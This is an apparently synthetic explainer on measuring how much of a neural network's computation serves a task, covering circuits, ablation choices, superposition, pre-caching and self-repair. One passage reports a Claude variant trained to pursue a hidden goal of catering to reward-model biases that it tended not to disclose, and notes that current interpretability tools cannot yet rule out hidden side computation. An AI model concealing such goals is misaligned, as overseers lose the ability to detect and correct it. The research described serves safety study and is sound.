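# Measuring what fraction of a network's computation serves its task

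## The question and the parts of a network it concerns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples, but nobody specifies what each weight should do. When a trained network performs a task, some of its computation produces the answer, while the rest may do nothing, duplicate work or serve another purpose. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, has several tools for estimating these shares.

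Llama3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, correctly completes "226 – 68 =" with 158. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces where such answers come from. In the second half of the network, they come mostly from about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5 percent of the units there. One of these units is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to other patterns in the two numbers. No single unit performs the subtraction; 158 gets the highest score because many small contributions add up. When the researchers froze the other 98.5 percent of units in those layers at average values, the model could still do arithmetic. Those units also compute something in an ordinary run, but the experiment doesn't show what.

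### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Llama3-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In this model every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt has four tokens (226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign), plus a marker that starts every text. For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

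These vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B), each of which adds its output to a running total at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

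Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes weights, which sum to one, over that token and the ones before it. The head then takes a weighted average of vectors that it computes from those tokens' streams (the "value" vectors) and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the subtraction, a few heads copy information about 226, 68 and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The MLP block works on one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. The 200 units per layer in the arithmetic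 example are neurons of this kind.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every part only ever adds to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a plain sum:

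$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m_l\Big)\, W_U$$

Here $x$ is the final token's starting vector, $a_h$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of head $h$ and MLP block $l$ at that token, and $W_U$ is the unembedding.

This sum covers only direct contributions to the answer's logit, so it doesn't show each part's full share of the answer. A part can add almost nothing to the logit directly and still be indispensable. For example, the first MLP block in Llama3-8B matters a good deal for arithmetic, but Nikankin and colleagues found its effect at the positions of the two numbers and the operator. The unembedding isn't applied to the streams at those positions when the model produces the answer, so their content reaches the answer through attention heads.

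The loss measures how badly the model predicted, and is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In an example with made-up numbers, the correct token, 158, has a logit of 12, 148 has a logit of 9, and every other token is negligible. Softmax then gives 158 a probability of 95 percent, for a loss of 0.05. Removing a neuron that had added 2 to the logit of 158 lowers the probability to 73 percent and raises the loss to 0.31. Removing a neuron that had added 2 to both logits does not change the probability or the loss, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

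### Task, circuit and remainder

Saying which computation was "for the answer" requires a task, meaning a set of inputs and a score for the outputs. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per arithmetic operator to find the relevant parts and another 100 to test them, and they included only prompts that the model completes correctly. Their score was the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. The share of computation that serves the task could differ with other prompts or another score.

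Whether a computation counts as serving the task can depend on what the score covers, as an example in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active inside it. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Most of this planning looks like surplus if the score covers only the next word, but it is central to the task if the score covers the whole couplet.

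A component is any unit that a method can remove or score, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, or something more abstract. The number of components in a network depends on which unit is chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that someone says carries out a task. The remainder is everything that a given method has not assigned to the task, so it depends on the method as well as the task, and a better method can shrink it without any change to the network.

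The basic way to test such an assignment is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the present input, such as zero or an average, and seeing how the score changes. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to Llama-3-8B on a large scale, using averages to block all exchange of information between tokens for nearly the first half of the layers. In the next two layers, only the last token could gather information from the others, and after that it had to finish alone. The reduced network still got 99.5 percent of the three-number sums that the intact model gets right. The figure was only 85.4 percent for additions of two numbers and 71.0 percent for multiplications. The researchers had tuned their cuts on three-number sums, and some of what they cut was evidently needed for problems that a person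 would find easier.

A deeper difficulty with sorting components into circuit and remainder is that one component can hold several unrelated features (properties of the input). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. The overlap makes one active feature look slightly like the others being active too, but rare features seldom occur together, so this interference does little harm. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it leads unrelated features to share components. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude more generally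 that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads and layers.

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and general-knowledge questions, and ablated each one. With heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and using one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one of the models, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. They offer superposition as one explanation. Another is that some blocks do general work that every task needs, in which case it seems a bit arbitrary to call them part of the circuit for addition.

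### Four kinds of computation outside the circuit

Some of the remainder is idle. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute has to put its attention somewhere. Many heads put nearly all of it on the opening marker, whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the stream. A token that collects attention like this is called an attention sink. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, zeroed the heads that looked inactive in 14 models, choosing them separately for each input. On average they could zero more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the intact model's. For most of the models, the best sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in its layer. This is decent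 evidence that the heads are idle, but it comes from one exam, and heads that aren't needed for multiple-choice questions may matter in a long essay.

Even idle heads need careful treatment. Mamidanna and colleagues could cut most of the links between tokens, but performance collapsed when they cut the links to the opening marker. Presumably, idle heads that attend to the marker have to attend to real content once those links are gone.

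Redundant or backup computation, by contrast, does bear on the answer. If two components supply the same piece of information, the network loses the answer only when both are removed. The arithmetic neurons probably come close to this. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, which only has to exceed the next-highest logit, so removing one neuron should often leave the answer unchanged. Someone who ablated them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters, even though together they produce the result. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trace the interest in spare heads to two studies from 2019, which permanently removed heads from transformers with little loss of performance. That result alone does not show whether the heads were idle or whether others duplicated their work.

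Another part of the remainder is computation that is useful on other inputs. A model that can write French and fix computer code doesn't need most of that ability to subtract 68 from 226, and for a narrow task this is probably the bulk of the remainder. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in the model Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on text from Wikipedia, so it would seem idle if tested only on encyclopedia articles. Such a component might also stay active without serving the task, for example if it detects that 226 is even but nothing later in the network uses the fact. Arithmetic neurons can themselves be part of the remainder on other tasks, such as translation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ablating a model's arithmetic neurons wrecked its arithmetic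 and left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. The same holds within arithmetic, where roughly 45 percent of the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for each operator were important for that operator alone.

The last possibility is a side process, meaning organised computation that serves something other than the assigned task, whether or not it affects the present output. Anthropic's page mentions a deliberate example, in which researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of catering to the biases of reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training. The variant tended not to disclose this goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the network. A model can cater to these biases only through its answers, so this goal had to affect the output eventually. The definition also covers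 computation that does not affect the current answer, which the architecture allows. According to Elhage and Nanda's group, the unembedding mostly interacts with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and layers can use the others to pass information among themselves. Layers can pass ordinary intermediate results this way too, so finding such information is not in itself evidence of a side process.

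Suppose that ablating one component on "226 – 68 =" leaves the probability of 158 unchanged. The component may be idle, a backup may cover for it, it may matter only on French text, or it may belong to a side process whose results have no bearing on 158. This measurement can't distinguish these cases, but further tests can help. An idle component has a small output, ablating several components at once can reveal backups, and a component for French will matter on French prompts. A side process is harder to test for, because the tester doesn't know what the process does or which inputs would reveal it. Superposition can also cause the opposite mistake. If a component serves both the subtraction and a side process, ablating it changes the answer, and the method then counts the whole component as serving the task.

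Attention patterns alone may not show whether a head is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process images, and found that heads with the same attention pattern were doing two different things. Some were idle in the way described above, with value vectors at the sink less than a fifth of the usual size. Others had value vectors of ordinary size at the sink, which they used to add a shared update to tokens across the whole image. Distinguishing the two kinds required measuring the value vectors and the heads' outputs.

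Safety researchers care about computation that doesn't serve the task because a capable model might do its assigned work well while also computing something unwanted. Sharkey and colleagues put monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition first in their list of the field's goals. In 2025, the tools were still far from covering a whole model. Anthropic reported that even on short, simple prompts, its method "only captures a fraction of the total computation".

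## What to count, and which way a bound runs

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, can complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom found a mango, and Tom gave it to" with the right name. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a circuit for this task that leaves out 98.8 percent of the connections between components. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the same task in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, and their circuit still contained every MLP block and 57 percent of the attention heads. The fraction of the network that does the task is therefore about 1 percent when counting connections but 100 percent when counting MLP blocks.

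### What each unit leaves out

Both figures can be right because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. Haider and colleagues' own method removes components directly. It kept 24 percent of the heads, half of the MLP blocks and 26 percent of the neurons inside those blocks, and its circuit was about as accurate (96 percent against 95). Counting components ignores how much of each one the task uses, since a block with thousands of neurons counts once even if the task needs only ten of them. Counting the connections between components also ignores what happens inside them.

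A neuron stays active until every weight leading into it is removed, so counting weights is less precise than it looks. Haider and colleagues also tested DiscoGP, which removes individual weights as well as connections, and it didn't eliminate any MLP blocks on this task. A weight count also counts every weight equally, including those that only multiply zeros on the inputs in question.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, converts some of these units into a common one. It counts a component as its number of outgoing connections multiplied by the fraction of its neurons that are in the circuit. A block with 40 outgoing connections and a quarter of its neurons in the circuit would count as 10 connections. This makes circuits from different methods comparable, but only by assuming that all connections count equally.

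Whatever the unit, researchers have to test the same thing they count. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five models. They tested each circuit in two ways, keeping either only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Someone who reported the number of selected connections with the accuracy from the looser test would be attributing a much larger circuit's accuracy to a small one.

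The most literal way to measure computation is to count arithmetic operations. In a standard transformer, this count depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on its content. An idle head that attends only to the start-of-text token performs as many multiplications as a head that carries the answer. The total is therefore easy to state, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the results.

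Another option is to measure how much of the variance in activations across inputs a given feature explains. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It learned both perfectly, but just before the output, the simple property explained over 50 percent of the variance and the complicated one only about 5 percent. Variance is a poor proxy for computation here, since the complicated property presumably took more computation. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could carry out any calculation with no readable trace in its activity. They note that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, so it better illustrates the limits of what variance can rule out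 than how real networks work.

The size of a component's output can also be a poor measure of how much the component matters. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, relative to what is already there. The contributions drop sharply around the middle of the network. But when they skipped layers one at a time, the later layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction as the earlier ones.

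That second experiment measured influence on the output, which is the natural unit for asking what produces an answer and can be expressed in terms of loss. But measuring influence leaves out everything whose removal changes nothing, and shares of influence need not add up. For example, if two components back each other up, removing either one alone changes nothing, so their separate effects sum to zero even though removing both would change the output.

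Measuring influence or loss can miss a hidden side process entirely, because the process may not affect the output being scored. Counting components, weights or operations includes the process in the total but doesn't show which of them belong to it.

### Bounding the task and bounding everything else

Suppose a network has $n$ units, and a researcher finds a circuit of $c$ units that still does the task when all the others are ablated. If $t$ is the smallest number of units that could do the task, the researcher has shown that

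$$t \le c.$$

This is an upper bound on what the task needs, and a better search can only lower it. Ruling out a side process requires an upper bound on a different quantity, the number $s$ of units that do off-task work. The most that the circuit can offer is

$$s \le n - c,$$

and even this holds only if the $c$ units do nothing besides the task. As $c$ falls, the bound on $t$ gets tighter and the bound on $s$ gets looser. The GPT-2 circuit with 1.2 percent of the connections is impressive as a statement about the task. As a statement about the rest of the network, it leaves 98.8 percent of the connections unexplained.

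Choosing a larger circuit doesn't solve the problem. A circuit with irrelevant units can still do the task, and the side process might be in those units, so passing the test doesn't show that everything in the circuit serves the task.

A made-up network of ten units shows how the usual tests behave. Its output is the sum of what the units write to it, and the correct output is 10.

| Units | What they do | Output after removing one of them |
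|---|---|---|
| 2 task units | Each writes 5 | 10, because a backup fills in |
| 2 backups | Each writes 5, but only if its task unit is gone | 10 |
| 1 idle unit | Its output is always zero | 10 |
| 3 side units | They compute something that the output never reads | 10 |
| 2 cancelling units | One writes +4 and the other −4 | 6 or 14 |

Removing the units one at a time identifies only the cancelling pair as important. The researcher would conclude that two of the ten units matter, which is the right number, but would pick the wrong two. The task units look dispensable because they have backups, which real models have too. The pair looks essential, although the network would do equally well if both its units were removed.

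The pair comes from a LessWrong post by Niels and Iván, two participants in an AI safety research training programme, who used it to criticise standard tests of circuits. In their example, a circuit made of one working unit and a cancelling pair passes a test for whether every unit is needed. Counting the pair as a single unit doesn't change what the network computes, but the circuit then fails the test because removing that unit has no effect.

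Now suppose the researcher removes the other eight units at once and keeps the two task units. The output is still 10, so the task needs at most two of the ten units. This result is correct and useful, but neither experiment shows that the three side units exist. This one removed them along with the other five, and the output would have been the same if they had been idle.

The two backups would also have passed this test, since they start writing once the task units are gone. The network therefore contains two circuits that do the task and have no unit in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines complement accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the same task after removing only the circuit. Here the complement would score perfectly, which would show that there are backups somewhere among the eight. It wouldn't reveal the side units, because they don't affect the score in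 this test either.

Real networks also have more than one sufficient circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in one small network that each reproduced its behaviour with zero error. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), pretrained language models also have alternative groups of neurons, more often when the model's answer is uncertain. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, using words of different frequencies and repeating each search three times. The circuits differed in structure, but those found on rare words worked about as well on common ones, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that the search picks one of a family of interchangeable circuits.

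"The fraction that the task uses" is ambiguous even after someone has chosen a unit to count. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) collected 330 circuits for a single task in GPT-2 small by varying the search settings. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 (1.4 percent) appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 (0.02 percent) appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. The larger figure is closer to what the network *could* use for the task, and the smaller one to what it can hardly do without. The remaining 98.6 percent of connections appeared in no circuit, and these searches were not designed to find out what they do.

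A useful upper bound on $s$ requires accounting for the remainder piece by piece, which is feasible in the ten-unit network. Removing the cancelling units together shows that they have no net effect. Removing each task unit along with other units reveals its backup, and recording the idle unit over many inputs shows that it never does anything. Three active units remain unexplained. If the other seven do nothing else, $s$ is at most 3. In a language model, the same procedure would leave much more unexplained, and a good part of that would probably be computation that is useful for something other than the next word.

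### Computation that serves a later token

The stream at each token is used both to predict the next token and to supply information to later ones. Computation at one position may therefore help a prediction ten words later without helping any before it.

Training encourages this. If $h_i$ is the stream at token $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at token $j$, then the training signal that reaches $h_i$ is

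$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}.$$

The first term trains the network to predict the next token well, and the sum trains it to store whatever will help it predict later ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much difference the sum makes. Earlier studies had shown that a model's internal state at one token carries some information about tokens several steps ahead. One explanation, which they call pre-caching, is that the network computes things it doesn't need yet because they will be useful later. The other, the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, is that it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. To separate the two explanations, they trained "myopic" models with the sum deleted from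 the training signal. A myopic model can still read earlier tokens, but training doesn't reward it for preparing anything in advance. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built an artificial task that nearly requires it. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but with probability $p$ it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each step and add them up later. Ordinary models learned to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at step $n$, where it has no immediate use. Their error was below 0.1, while the myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

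The ordinary model did this even at $p = 0.01$. At that setting, the chance that none of the next ten steps needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent. So most of the sines the model computed never affected any answer. An observer of a single run would see organised computation with no effect on the output, although training on the task produced all of it.

Natural language gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on short passages:

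| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 94 percent of that reduction, leaving a gap of 0.12. The researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In Pythia models, which they trained further from existing checkpoints, the gap grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

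The other 6 percent does not measure the share of computation that serves later tokens, because the myopic model is a different network and the gap is the net result of two effects. Without pre-caching, a model can do better on the next token but has less to draw on later. Wu and colleagues point out that both effects could be large and nearly cancel. To check, they trained another model that read the ordinary model's stored states and could use all its own computation for the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model's, so pre-caching was making the ordinary model's next-token predictions only slightly worse. This result limits only how much pre-caching harms next-token prediction, since a network with spare capacity could do a good deal of preparation with almost no such harm.

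Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger effect in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained tiny models on simple children's stories and measured a gap of 0.76 (3.29 against 2.53), six times the GPT-2 figure. The texts, models and method were all different. In Wu and colleagues' method, the weights that a head uses to read earlier tokens still learn from the current prediction. Rofin and colleagues describe a block that cuts off this signal too, which probably explains some of the difference.

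They also identified another source of computation with no immediate use, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a network that computes a useful feature at one position will tend to compute it at others where it isn't needed. In a model trained on the board game Othello, both mechanisms helped the model represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than the relevant ones.

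Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether the two uses of the stream interfere with each other. They gave the model two steps per token, one to store information for later and one to make the prediction. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.068 for the largest (1.7 billion weights). A comparison model that had the extra step but didn't separate the roles improved by 0.048, so most of the gain came from the additional computation. The separation itself contributed about 0.02, which hardly changed with model size, so the two roles seem to compete only mildly.

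It is also possible to measure the split in a finished model. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at the earlier tokens of a text only, and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Work that later tokens can reuse seems to happen mostly in the first half, although this rests on ten maths problems. For single features, Rofin and colleagues use a ratio. They ablate a feature at token $i$ and record $d_j$, the change in the model's prediction of token $j$:

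$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means the feature matters mainly for later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, features with very high or very low $Q$ were disproportionately about code and other formal text. Features with high $Q$ were *less* useful than others for predicting upcoming tokens, which fits the breadcrumbs account of why such predictions work.

Computation for a later word sometimes also affects the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-weight model usually produced the correct article, and features for "accountant" were already active when it produced "an". Ablating these features made "an" less likely, so even a score limited to the next token would count this planning. In rhyming couplets, the models often selected a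 rhyme early, but this seldom affected the words leading up to it.

Finding information about a later token inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers that could read a couplet's coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tried. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because those models took the rhyme directly from the earlier rhyming word. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may simply collect at the line break because heads there attend to the rhyming word.

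As with Claude's planned rhymes, scoring the whole continuation counts some of this computation as part of the task, such as a sine that the model needs six steps later. It still excludes the sines that no later step needs and the unused rhyme information at the line break. Like the three side units, these have no effect on any output in the run, so a bound on off-task computation has to include them unless someone can show separately that they are harmless.

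## Removing components and watching the output

Nearly every circuit described so far relies on ablation, and a single ablation takes two runs of the model. In a standard test case, called indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small should complete "Ann and Tom found a mango, and Tom gave it to" with "Ann". The researcher first runs the model normally and records how far the logit of "Ann" exceeds that of "Tom". In the second run, the researcher replaces the output of a chosen attention head with a different vector, so all later components work from an altered residual stream. The drop in the gap between the two logits, averaged over many prompts, is the head's measured importance for the task.

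### What to put in a component's place

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, which removes the head from the sum. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. When the prompts follow a fixed pattern, researchers often use the head's output on a counterfactual prompt, which here would be the same sentence with different names.

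Replacing a component's output can do damage unrelated to lost information. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers only work properly when that vector is there. The head carries almost no information about the current prompt, but zeroing it could still wreck the answer. Resampling can also do harm by bringing in information from another prompt. If the new value comes from a sentence about Mary and Paul, it may push the model towards "Mary".

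Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the other kind of damage "spoofing". They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from constants, and a random draw can't do better on average than the best constant, $a^*$. So if zeroing a head does more damage than replacing its output with $a^*$, the excess must be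 spoofing.

On IOI, the excess accounted for most of the damage. The table compares the optimal constant with the other replacements for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% |

So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing came from zero being an unnatural value. The ranking of components from zeroing had a correlation of 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.91 for the ranking from the optimal constant. Li and Janson search for $a^*$ by gradient descent, so they may find a constant that is slightly worse than the best one, and even the best one may slightly distort the computation in later layers.

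Better replacements make components look less necessary, so circuits get smaller and the remainder grows.

Ablation can also make a component look relevant when it normally isn't. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a replacement changed a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

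### Six choices that move the score

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list for anyone who tests a circuit by ablation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Unit | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What to cut | A component's whole output, one connection between two components, or one full path from input to output |
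| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, random noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a run on an altered prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One paper compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. It then re-tested three known circuits, changing one choice at a time.

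One was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Its score is the percentage of the logit gap that remains when only the circuit is working:

$$\frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

$M$ stands for the full model's logits and $F$ for the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 percent, using mean ablation on whole heads. Their circuit also specifies which connections between heads matter, so Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. They reported a new score close to 150 percent in a LessWrong post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally weakens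 that preference.

The score also fell when activations were resampled instead of averaged, and when ablation covered every token position. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than dividing the two averages. Some prompts scored above 10,000 percent, which can happen when the full model rates the two names almost equally, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Few prompts scored near 100 percent, so the circuit does not closely match the full model on most prompts, even though the average is 87 percent.

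Another circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. The resampled values always came from a prompt about a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing. The result doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the recall happens, but it shows that an accuracy figure means little without the replacement value.

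A toy example suggests that no single removal method is the correct one. Researchers can compile a simple program into a transformer's weights, so they know what every part does. One such model reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves them intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys them. The circuits with and without this connection are both correct, and which one to prefer depends on whether knowing the position is part of the task.

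Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. For IOI, zeroing the components outside a circuit tests whether the circuit contains everything needed to produce a name. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates each circuit together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

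Small effects are especially vulnerable to this problem. Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits from rare words and from common words, and each circuit did slightly better on the kind of word it was extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, so it probably came from the resampled values rather than from specialisation.

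### When later components compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement, ablation can understate a component's importance, because later components compensate by changing their output. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated every layer's attention and MLP outputs in turn, replacing them with values from 15 other prompts.

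One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond to the change. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, since ablating a layer ought to disrupt later layers as well.

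Later layers respond to the ablation in two ways, which explains the difference. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. Ablating a middle layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.3.

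Self-repair was most predictable at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance in how the later layers changed. Almost all of the self-repair at that layer came from MLP blocks acting less strongly, so the word "repair" overstates the effect. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so teaches it to cope with missing ones. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

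Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to a broad sample of training text. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head.

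Part of the apparent repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other heads' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head they studied closely, zeroing shrank the stream on every token they looked at, and resampling did so on 91 percent.

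They also found individual neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. The formula counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, even though no other component has replaced the head's function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition is the general explanation. They worked with four models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply ablating these core neurons, the researchers varied the signal in them by a dose $\lambda$, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured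 how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. If a unit were a backup that switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

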